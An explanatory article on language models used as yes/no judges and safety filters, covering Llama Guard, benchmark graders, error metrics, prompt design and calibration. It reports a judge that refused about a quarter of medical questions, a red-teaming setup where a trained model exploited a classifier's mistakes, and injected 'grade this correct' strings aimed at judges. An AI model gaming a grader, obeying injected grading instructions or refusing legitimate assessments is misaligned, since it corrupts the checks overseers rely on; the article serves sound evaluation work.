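# Language models as yes/no classifiers of other models' outputs, and how their decision cutoffs are set

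## What does it mean for one model to classify another's output, and how are its errors counted?

A language model can answer a yes/no question about text that another language model wrote, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a reply gives dosage instructions. The judge is the model that answers the question, the target model is the one that wrote the text, and the criterion is the single property that the judge checks for. This is one form of LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), a practice that also includes rating and comparing outputs.

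Developers use model judges because the alternatives are either brittle or slow. A program can check whether an output contains the string "0.5", but it would reject "one half", which is the same answer. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code-based checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, and human experts as the standard for quality but the most expensive option. A model can grade free text at scale, but its verdicts may vary between runs and need checking against those of human graders.

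### From text to action

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a complete example. Llama Guard is a guard model, a language model that Meta fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. In the example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the target model tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one.

The judge receives this exchange inside a longer prompt. The prompt starts with an instruction to check the agent's messages for unsafe content, followed by a numbered list of categories that describes what the agent should not do and what it can do under each. The conversation comes next, and then the output format: the first line must read "safe" or "unsafe", and a second line lists any violated categories. Llama Guard outputs "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning. The verdict depends on the instruction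 as well as the text. When the instruction is to check the user's message instead, Llama Guard outputs "safe", because asking how to buy a tiger is not a crime.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). For Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so one of several ways to get a score from 0 to 1 is to take the probability that its first token is "unsafe". The operator compares this score with a cutoff, and an output that scores at or above the cutoff counts as a yes. If the zoo reply scores 0.93, it is labeled "unsafe" at a cutoff of 0.5 but passes at 0.95. Many systems ignore the score and use only the printed word. If the judge always prints the more probable of the two words, this is equivalent to setting the cutoff where they are equally likely.

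The label then leads to an action, and the action depends on what the operator wants the judge for.

### Scoring, filtering and rewarding

A benchmark counts a judge model's verdicts to score the model being tested. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 difficult academic questions with short, known answers, and uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge of whether each response matches the reference answer. *Eigen-Agent* (2025) uses the benchmark's official grading prompt and gives its wording. The judge first copies out the final answer, then explains any difference from the reference without trying to solve the problem itself, and then answers "yes" or "no". It accepts small numerical deviations but answers "no" if there is any ambiguity. Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests models, reports the percentage of answers judged correct as the model's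 score. "Positive" here means a correct answer, whereas for Llama Guard it means unsafe text.

A live filter, such as Llama Guard, checks each output before or while a user sees it. The system can then withhold the reply or pass the conversation to a different model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, messages that the safety guardrails flagged went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average; the testers recorded it in about 8% of their tasks, mostly on scientific questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's rules forbid questions about weapons of mass destruction, so many of those refusals were probably false alarms if the criterion is real danger, but they may have been correct if it is closer to "touches on sensitive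 biology".

The third use is to supply a reward in training. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, looked for questions that would provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. One language model wrote the questions, the chatbot answered, and a classifier estimated the probability *r* that the answer was offensive. In one version of the experiment, they trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning with a reward of −log(1 − *r*), which is about 0.7 when *r* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *r* is 0.99. The reward is calculated directly from *r*, without a cutoff. Only the question-writing model was trained, but a developer who wanted a politer chatbot could reward it for a low *r* in the same way.

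In the most aggressive run, the classifier labelled more than 40% of the chatbot's replies to the trained question writer offensive, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A model in training tends to produce more of whatever the classifier scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. An error that would change a benchmark result by a fraction of a point can therefore lead the trained model to repeat the same kind of misclassified output.

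### Verdicts, ratings and comparisons

A judge can rate an output, for example from 1 to 10, or choose the better of two outputs, instead of answering yes or no. A rating preserves degrees of quality, but two raters may mean different things by a 6. Choosing between two outputs needs no absolute standard, so it suits ranking models. However, it doesn't show whether either output is acceptable, and a filter that checks one reply at a time has nothing to compare it with. The number of pairs to compare also grows with the square of the number of systems.

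A yes/no verdict can be enough on its own if the criterion is precise. Anthropic's test for this is that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same pass/fail verdict.

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, tested whether people agree more on yes/no questions than on ratings. They broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. A request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, for example, yields "Is each of the generated hotel reviews just one sentence long?" Three experts assessed five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, first with a rating from 1 to 5 and then with the yes/no questions. To compare the two methods, Qin and colleagues converted both sets of results into judgments of whether one model did better than another, did worse, or tied. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree only as often as they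 would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.28 for the ratings and 0.53 for the yes/no questions.

This is decent evidence for combining small questions with binary answers, but it doesn't separate their effects, because the experts gave one rating per response but answered about four or five yes/no questions on average across the benchmark. They also always gave the ratings first, so they knew the responses better when they answered the yes/no questions. Some criteria stay vague in any format, such as the InFoBench question about whether a questionnaire is "helpful".

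A binary answer gives no partial credit. If one of the ten hotel reviews runs to two sentences, the answer is "no", just as it would be if all ten did. Qin and colleagues still get a graded score for each model by dividing the number of requirements it met by the total number of requirements.

### Counting the errors

If 100 of 1,000 outputs are true yes cases, the base rate is 10%. A judge might label 90% of the true yes cases "yes" but also wrongly label 10% of the true no cases "yes".

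| | True answer: yes | True answer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: yes** | 90 hits | 90 false alarms | 180 |
| **Judge: no** | 10 misses | 810 correct rejections | 820 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of actual yes cases that the judge labels "yes". In the first column, that is 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of actual no cases that the judge labels "yes". In the second column, that is 90 of 900, or 10%. Some papers give its complement, the specificity, which is 90%. Precision is the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are correct. In the top row, that is 90 of 180, or 50%, even though the judge errs on only 10% of yes cases and 10% of no cases. Precision falls further as yes cases become rarer.

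Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is (90 + 810) / 1,000, or 90%. A judge that always output "no" would also score 90%, but it would miss every yes case.

That constant answer is a useful baseline, and *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reports it next to its own judge's results. The benchmark asks a target model 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the judge marks each answer true or false, with "true" as the positive. On answers from the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, the judge matched human labels 96% of the time. Calling every answer false matched them 80% of the time, because the model was often wrong. With a prompt that encouraged falsehoods, calling every answer false was 87.5% accurate, compared with 84.8% for a standard word-overlap measure. About 94% of a human participant's answers were true, so always answering "true" would have been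 more accurate on them than the trained judge, which scored 89.5%.

Precision also depends on which answer counts as positive. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses both forms of the question, "is the Answer correct?" and "is the Answer incorrect?". If the judge in the table made the same decisions under a reversed question, its yes and no answers would swap, and safe text would count as positive. Its precision on the same outputs would then be 810 of 820, or 99%, instead of 50%.

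The next table gives the common measures for the judge above, for a judge that always outputs "no", and for the original judge with the question reversed. TP stands for true positives (hits), FP for false positives (false alarms), FN for false negatives (misses) and TN for true negatives (correct rejections).

| Measure | Formula | Judge above | Always "no" | Question reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
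| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 50% | undefined | 99% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Youden's J | TPR − FPR | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |

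F1 combines precision and recall and leaves out correct rejections, which is why it changes so much when the question flips. In the last row, "chance" is the agreement to expect if the judge assigned its labels at random while keeping the same number of yeses and the same number of noes. These measures all describe a judge at one cutoff, whereas the area under the ROC curve (AUC) covers every cutoff. AUC is the probability that a random yes case gets a higher score than a random no case.

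*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who use a judge to compare models should choose it by balanced accuracy or, equivalently, by J. If a share *x* of a model's outputs are true yes cases, the judge will label a share TPR · *x* + FPR · (1 − *x*) as yes. The judge above would label 18% of outputs as yes for a model with a true rate of 10%, and 26% for a second model with a true rate of 20%. The measured gap is 8 points instead of 10 because it equals the true gap multiplied by J. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the difference, as long as its error rates are the same for both models.

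Collot and colleagues illustrate the choice of metric with two judges on 1,000 outputs, 83 of them safety violations (the positive here). One judge catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms; the other catches 47 and raises 69. The second has higher accuracy (89.5% to 84.7%) but lower balanced accuracy (75% to 81%). A judge that always answered "no violation" would have an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either, so accuracy is plainly the wrong guide. For purposes other than comparing models, it is less clear that the first judge is better. An operator who loses a customer with every false alarm might sensibly choose the second, and Collot and colleagues advise looking at the separate error rates too.

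They also ran 100,000 simulated contests among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best in 75% of contests, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's two error rates at random between 0 and 1, which makes half of the candidates worse than a coin flip. Judges on a real shortlist are more alike, so the advantage of balanced accuracy could be different there.

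### Early history

GPT-judge, which Lin and colleagues built for TruthfulQA, is an early example of the whole procedure. They fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 22,000 question-and-answer pairs with true/false labels, took the probability of the token "yes" as the score, and applied a cutoff. To test it on an unfamiliar family of models, they left that family's answers out of the training data. They summarise its accuracy as 90–96%, but their full results fall to 80% for GPT-3 with a prompt for long-form answers, and long, qualified answers were a known weakness of the judge.

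Perez and colleagues applied the idea at a larger scale the following year. Their classifier had 1.4 billion parameters, and the chatbot it checked was 200 times larger. The classifier flagged 18,444 (3.7%) of the chatbot's replies to half a million generated questions. The researchers wrote that when false alarms are common, flagged replies should only be treated as candidates for further checking, and that when misses are the concern, one can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

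Both classifiers had learned one fixed task. Inan and colleagues instead put the policy into the prompt of their classifier, Llama Guard, so that an operator could rewrite the policy's categories without retraining the model. During training, they deleted categories at random from its examples. When they deleted the category that a text violated, they changed the text's label to "safe", which taught the model to apply only the categories listed in its prompt.

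InFoBench, a month later, put its yes/no questions to GPT-4 without fine-tuning it. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, and crowd workers agreed with it 84% of the time. Qin and colleagues reported that, for the 50 instructions, GPT-4 cost $19.40 and took an hour, while the experts cost $1,416 and took 24 hours.

At these prices, later benchmarks used models for more of the work. In *XIFBench* (2025), a test of instruction following in several languages, GPT-4o also writes the yes/no questions, and two human annotators review the questions for a tenth of the instructions. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, uses a model for every verdict, on both the final answer and a checklist of intermediate conclusions. *Mr.LHDR* neither audits these verdicts by hand nor compares them with human labels, so the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates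 on that benchmark are unknown.

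## How should the question be put to the judge?

A prompt for a yes/no judge usually contains the criterion, definitions for borderline cases, the text to judge, and instructions on whether to reason first and how to write the answer. Some prompts also include a few worked examples. Even when the text stays the same, changing any other part of the prompt can change the verdict.

### The parts of a judge prompt

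The criterion should name something a reader could point to in the text. The definitions must settle the cases it still leaves open. The judge prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) has three rules for such cases. If a criterion has several parts, the response must meet all of them. If it lists examples after a phrase like "such as", the response need not mention those examples. If it describes something undesirable, the judge must still report whether the response meets it, not whether the response is good. Without the last rule, "yes" could mean either that the response contains an error or that it avoids one. The default prompt of *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, covers another common case by telling the judge to be strict about facts but flexible about wording.

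A small gap in a definition can cause many wrong verdicts. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tests how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, and one of its criteria penalises refusals. Before grading any agents, Gumus sent each criterion to the judge with an empty answer, which should meet none of them. On 14 of 30 questions, the judge treated the empty answer as a refusal. Gumus reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal in the text, and all 745 criteria then passed the check. The check takes little effort and needs no human labels, but it can't find criteria that the judge misapplies only to real answers.

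The judge needs different information for different criteria. The reply alone is enough to check whether it states a dose, but checking whether it answers the user's request also requires the request. To check whether an answer is correct, the judge usually needs a reference answer and a rule for near matches. Anthropic describes a benchmark, CORE-Bench, that marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model less restrictive agent software, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

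A reference answer can also mislead the judge. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) replaced students' answers with fixed strings, such as "Solution" or an instruction to grade the answer as correct. The judge rejected more than 90% of these, but for some of those it accepted, it had reconstructed a correct justification from the reference material and credited the student with it.

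Examples can show the judge where to draw the line, but it may not follow them. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave fact-checking judges four possible verdicts: supports, refutes, not enough information, and conflicting. The prompt listed four conditions for "conflicting", told the judge not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three examples, all with the verdict "conflicting". The judges still chose "not enough information" and "conflicting" too rarely. Anthropic sensibly advises developers to let a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, but a judge that rarely does so may still be unsure of its other answers.

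If the judge is asked to explain its verdict, the explanation should come first. A language model writes its output in order, so reasons written after the verdict can't influence it. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for reasons first raised balanced accuracy by 7 to 9 points. However, this order also affects the score on which the verdict is based.

The judge should answer in a format that a program can read unambiguously. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several skills, requires its judges to fill in a fixed data structure. The program also needs to recognise when the judge has given no verdict. In *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a Claude Sonnet judge refused about a quarter of the questions about medical research passages, while most of the other judges refused none. If a program counted those refusals as "no", it would report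 a result for text that the judge never assessed.

### What a reference answer contributes

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) measured how much judges depend on the reference answer and the grading criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times, along with a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers, for 3,456 grades in all. The blank sheet always received zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. Differences between the models' answers explained 95.6% of the variance in their scores. Differences between judges explained only 0.2%, and more expensive judges gave nearly the same scores as cheaper ones.

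Lin then removed parts of the prompt for 12 of the questions and had the six judges grade the answers again. The table gives the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the response | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer and grading criteria | 0.880 |
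| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without either, scores also rose by about 7% of full marks, and the judges' reasoning effort began to matter. The judges could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the differences between scores shrank to about a third.

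This supports giving the judge a reference answer whenever there is one, but it doesn't show that criteria are unnecessary in general. Essays had no official answers, and the judges gave all six writers' essays nearly the same marks under every condition. No human graded the answers, so the experiment can't show whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. Most of the questions also had more than two possible marks, so the results may not carry over exactly to yes/no verdicts.

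Criteria did help in *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests whether judges notice faults in the work of AI research agents. Every judge tested was better at detecting faults in the agents' final outputs when given criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved the most, by 33.7 points. The effect was inconsistent for long records of how the agents worked, where the judge has to connect evidence from many steps.

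### Splitting a vague question

"Is this response bad?" could be asking whether the response is false, dangerous, rude or unhelpful. Two judges could disagree about the answer while agreeing on every fact about the text. For a medical chatbot, a developer might replace it with these questions:

| Narrow question | What the change fixes |
|---|---|
| Does the response tell the user to take a specific amount of a named medicine? ("Follow the label" does not count.) | It replaces an opinion with something visible in the text, and settles a borderline case. |
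| Does any recommended amount exceed the maximum in the attached table? | It separates giving a dose from giving a dangerous dose, and supplies the facts needed to tell them apart. |
| Did the user report a symptom on the attached list, and does the response fail to recommend emergency care? | It states when an omission matters, and shows that the judge needs the user's message. |
| Does the response explicitly decline to answer? | It separates unhelpfulness from danger, so that each can lead to a different action. |

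*GIM* requires each such criterion to be clear, measurable, and independent of the others, and to test only one aspect. The third question above combines two conditions, so a developer who wanted to know which one the judge got wrong would split it again.

Some questions stay difficult after splitting. Pan and colleagues found that most judges did worse than usual when deciding whether a response kept to its topic, met a quality requirement, completed the task or stayed in an assigned role. Judges also struggled with a response's formatting structure, which a program can often check instead. Gumus uses a program to detect invented citations by comparing the agent's sources with the documents the agent retrieved.

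Deng and colleagues tested whether giving judges fewer labels to choose from makes them agree more with experts. They gave Qwen 2.5 72B a science question, a reference answer, grading guidelines and a student's answer. With two labels, correct and incorrect, its accuracy was 76% and kappa was 0.51. With five labels, they fell to 57% and 0.34. Accuracy tends to fall when there are more wrong labels to choose from, but the fall in kappa suggests that this doesn't fully explain the drop.

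### Combining the answers

When a question is split into several, a rule has to combine the answers into one decision. Suppose the judge answers ten questions about possible violations, and a filter flags the output if any answer is "yes". If each question has a 2% false-positive rate and the mistakes are independent, the filter will flag a harmless output with probability 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Keeping the overall rate at 2% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.2% on each question.

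The judge's mistakes on different questions are rarely independent, because one ambiguous passage can mislead it on several of them. If each of the ten questions has a 2% false-alarm rate, the overall rate could be as low as 2%, if all the false alarms fall on the same outputs, and can't exceed 20%, the sum of the ten rates. A developer can measure the overall rate by running all ten questions on outputs known to be harmless.

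The next table compares three rules, assuming that each question has a 2% false-positive rate and a 90% true-positive rate and that mistakes are independent. Under the weighted rule, one serious violation counts for three points, the other nine count for one point each, and the filter flags outputs with at least three points.

| Rule | Flags a harmless output | Flags an output with one minor violation | Flags an output with one serious violation |
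|---|---|---|---|
| Any "yes" | 18% | 92% | 92% |
| At least two "yes" answers | 1.6% | 15% | 15% |
| Weighted sum of 3 or more | 2.1% | 2.9% | 90% |

Requiring two "yes" answers nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses most outputs with a single violation. The weighted rule keeps false alarms low and still catches the serious violation, although it ignores isolated minor ones.

An "all" rule suits a definition with several necessary conditions. A filter might flag a response only if it names a medicine, states an amount and recommends that the user take it. With the same error rates, the filter would flag 1.6% of responses that meet only two of the conditions. It would catch only 73% of those that meet all three, because the judge has to assess every condition correctly. Benchmarks that require a response to meet every criterion have the same problem. If the judge recognises each met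 criterion 95% of the time, a response that meets all ten will pass only 60% of the time.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, uses a weighted sum. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used HealthBench to test Google's AI Overviews, gives two examples. A response earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed dose. GPT-4.1 judges each criterion in a separate request, and a positive verdict means "criterion met", whether the criterion describes something good or bad.

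A response's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available. A negative score becomes zero. For example, a conversation might have three positive criteria, worth 7, 5 and 3 points, and one penalty of 8. A response that meets the first two and avoids the penalty scores 12/15, or 80%. If the judge wrongly applies the penalty, the score falls to 4/15, or 27%.

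To check the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 responses. It measured agreement with macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a judge that always gave the same answer could score no more than 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 graded responses and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians against one another.

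GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with a physician about as well as another physician would, but the physicians often disagreed with each other. The check also covered only 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations, whereas about 85% of the criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used were written for a single conversation. A specific criterion such as the one about antibiotics may well be easier to judge, but this check didn't test that.

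Other medical benchmarks suggest where the disagreements come from. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), physicians often disagreed with each other about plausible responses that left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. In *MedRealMM* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with physicians less on positive criteria than on negative ones (0.77 versus 0.92 on AC1, a measure of agreement corrected for chance), and physicians were more willing than GPT-5 to award the positive points. A rule about whether implied content counts might reduce both kinds of disagreement.

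The weights can also be disputed. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no transparent reason why one criterion is worth more than another. The choice of weights can affect rankings, as it did in *EvidenceAgentBench*, which uses the same formula. Two judges agreed on 94% of the decisions in its main test, but most of their disagreement concerned a four-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source, and this was enough to change how the agents ranked. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when judges disagree on a heavily weighted criterion.

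### One criterion at a time or all together?

Pan and colleagues compared separate requests for each criterion with a single request for the whole list. Their benchmark, RubricEval, contains 3,486 decisions about whether a response met one requirement of its instructions. On a sample of these, they measured balanced accuracy for two judges:

| Judge and prompt | All criteria together | One at a time |
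|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1, reasons first | 70.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasons first | 69.9% | 77.4% |

Judging each criterion in a separate request scored 7 to 12 points higher than judging them all together, but the choice of test cases favoured separate requests. To build the benchmark, Pan and colleagues had four models judge whole lists of criteria and kept only the decisions on which the models disagreed. These are the cases where judging everything together is least reliable. Many of the reference labels came from models that re-examined the disputed criteria and gave reasons, which is close to using separate requests.

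In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the comparison without selecting cases in this way and used newer judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). On 406 decisions from HealthBench, judging all the criteria together changed each judge's accuracy by less than one point. On about 800 decisions about students' chemistry answers, the changes ranged from −0.9 to +2.2 points. None of these changes was statistically significant.

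Individual verdicts changed more than the averages did. Depending on the judge, 3% to 12% of the HealthBench verdicts differed between the two methods. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, but across all the datasets in the study, changing the method altered more verdicts than repeating an identical request did. Such changes matter more for a filter, which acts on each verdict, than for a benchmark average, where they can cancel out.

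For a recent judge and a short list of clear criteria, one request for the whole list is probably good enough. Separate requests are safer with weaker judges or disputed cases, and they may also make different judges' results more comparable. Pan and colleagues had three models check the same responses against the same requirements. The scores ranged from 55% to 80% when the models judged all the requirements together without giving reasons, and from 62% to 74% when they judged each requirement in a separate request and gave reasons first.

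### Rephrasing, negation and the order of options

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether small changes in wording affect the answers of 25 judges. In the yes/no part of JudgeSense, a judge should answer "yes" if a statement from TruthfulQA is factually correct. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Each judge received each wording twice, because a judge's answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. The researchers took each judge's agreement between the two wordings and subtracted its agreement between identical prompts.

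On average, rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points on the yes/no task. The loss was about 1 point for Gemma 4 31B and 14 points for Magistral Small. On a separate task that involved rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, the average loss was 18.1 points. Grouping the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced that loss to 7.4 points, so most of the difference between the two tasks came from the number of possible answers.

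Yes/no verdicts are more stable partly because they hide small changes, such as a move from a confident "yes" to a doubtful one. A judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings also gets a perfect stability score, so a stable judge may still be inaccurate. The study included no OpenAI models and used only English prompts. Even so, the loss is large enough that a developer who rewords a judge's prompt should retest the judge on human-labelled examples.

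The wording of the judged text can also affect the verdict. Deng and colleagues altered students' answers and found that paraphrasing had little effect on grading accuracy, while replacing words with synonyms reduced it the most. Some of the replacements changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so some changes in the verdict were justified.

Negated questions can cause recording errors. An earlier version of JudgeSense included a prompt that asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate. The analysis treated "yes" as the same verdict under every prompt, so it counted consistent judges as contradicting themselves. The apparent disagreement rate was almost identical for every judge, which showed that the fault was in the benchmark.

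Negating the question can also change a judge's verdict. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) used a model's internal activity to predict its answers. The predictions had a median AUC of 0.92 for the ordinary yes/no question and 0.68 for the negated one, where the AUC ranged from 0.16 to 0.86 across combinations of model and dataset. When the two verdicts disagreed, the internal activity still predicted the answer to the ordinary question, with an AUC of 0.95. This suggests that negation interferes more with turning a judgement into an answer than with the judgement itself. That is a good reason to phrase criteria positively, although these figures don't measure how often negation makes a verdict wrong.

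The evidence on the order of options is weaker. JudgeSense swaps the order of two candidate texts when a judge has to choose between them, but it doesn't compare "YES or NO" with "NO or YES". Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle the order of the possible verdicts as a precaution. A developer can test whether order affects a particular judge by running the same labelled examples with the options in both orders.

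## How does a yes or no become a score?

A score shows whether a judge that prints "yes" is nearly certain or nearly undecided. Developers can calculate it from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", ask the judge to state it, or count the "yes" answers over repeated runs. Even without access to the probabilities, they can sometimes find out whether the score is above a given cutoff.

### The token score

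Before it outputs a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary. The token score keeps only the two answer words:

*s* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Both probabilities have the same sum in their denominators, so it cancels. If *d* is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", what remains is the logistic function of *d*:

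*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

With logits of 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the difference *d* is 1.5 and the score is 1 / (1 + 0.22), or 0.82. Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same score, because the score depends only on *d*.

Dividing by P(yes) + P(no) accounts for any probability the judge assigns to other tokens, such as a capitalised "Yes" or the first word of an explanation. If other tokens had half of the probability in this example, P(yes) would be only 0.41, even though "yes" would still be more than four times as likely as "no".

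Developers can also steer the judge towards the two words by starting its answer for it. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) ended their prompts with the beginning of a structured answer, stopping where the label belongs. In a check on Qwen2.5-32B, the two labels together received more than 99% of the probability on average.

*Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues, 2026) compared the token score with two alternatives. The judge, MedGemma-27B, answered yes/no questions about medical images instead of another model's text, but the calculation is the same. On the chest X-rays of the CheXpert dataset, the average AUC was 0.819 for the token score, 0.777 for P(yes) alone, and 0.743 for a probability that the model wrote out as text. The token score had the highest AUC on four of the six datasets,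 and P(yes) alone was slightly better on the other two.

The score also contained information that was missing from the printed answers. Asked whether an X-ray showed no abnormality, MedGemma answered "no" for every image, so it identified none of the normal X-rays. Yet its AUC on this question was 0.921. With a cutoff of 0.005, chosen on separate images, it identified 94.5% of the normal X-rays but also classified 30.4% of the abnormal ones as normal. On a question about support devices, the printed answers erred in the other direction, reporting a device in 89% of the images without one. Changing the cutoff doesn't always help. On a question about glaucoma in photographs of the eye, the AUC was 0.49, no better than chance.

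Each decision took 53 to 79 milliseconds on one graphics processor because the model outputs a single token. Decision models such as Jev package this approach as a product, returning a choice and a probability without writing text. Wienholt and colleagues cite early evaluations in which Jev ranked cases well across 37 datasets, but 0.5 was often a poor cutoff for its probabilities too. A review found no accuracy advantage so far for decision models over token scores from ordinary language models.

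### When the probabilities are hidden

With providers that return only the model's text, the simplest alternative is to ask the judge for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. A "no" with 90% confidence becomes a score of 0.10. These scores are coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100% and is mostly a multiple of 5. A judge that follows this pattern uses only about five values for "yes" and five for "no", which leaves few places to put a cutoff.

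Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the judge's choice of tokens, and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. With five samples, the score can take only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It is also noisy. If the judge answers "yes" 90% of the time, the probability that all five samples are "yes", giving a score of 1, is 0.9^5, or 59%. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tried between 5 and 30 samples and got the best results with ten, which takes about ten times as much computation as a single verdict.

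An operator with a fixed cutoff doesn't need the whole score, only which side of the cutoff it falls on. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, show how to get this one bit of information from a provider that lets users add a constant to the logit of a chosen token. The score is at least *t* exactly when

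*d* ≥ log(*t* / (1 − *t*))

Subtracting log(*t* / (1 − *t*)) from the logit of "yes" therefore makes the judge print "yes" exactly when its original score was at or above *t*. The score in the earlier example was 0.82. For a cutoff of 0.9, the constant is log 9, or about 2.2. The "yes" logit falls from 2.0 to −0.2, which is below the 0.5 for "no", so the judge prints "no". For a cutoff of 0.8, the constant is about 1.4. The "yes" logit falls only to 0.6, which is still above 0.5, so the judge prints "yes".

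This method needs a judge that chooses only between the two words and always prints the more probable one. Some providers don't offer the necessary setting.

### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its scores match how often the true label is yes. For example, about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 should be true yes cases. Most studies measure calibration with the judge's confidence, which is the probability of the label it chose (*s* for a "yes" and 1 − *s* for a "no").

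Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the mismatch. The researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a judge gives 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 95% and gets 88% of them right, and gives another 200 with an average confidence of 65% and gets 60% right. With these two groups as the bins, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5, or 6.6 percentage points. The result depends on the choice of bins, and overconfident and underconfident verdicts in the same bin can cancel out.

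Radharapu and colleagues compared several sources of confidence for judges that reason before choosing the better of two responses. One was a probe, a small linear model trained on the judge's internal activity to predict whether the judge's verdict was right. The table gives the ECE for two of the judges; lower is better.

| Test and judge | Stated confidence | Share of ten votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
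| Which response is correct? Llama 70B | 13.1% | 20.2% | 2.5% |
| Which response is correct? Qwen 32B | 10.8% | 13.7% | 2.8% |
| Which response did people prefer? Llama 70B | 12.1% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
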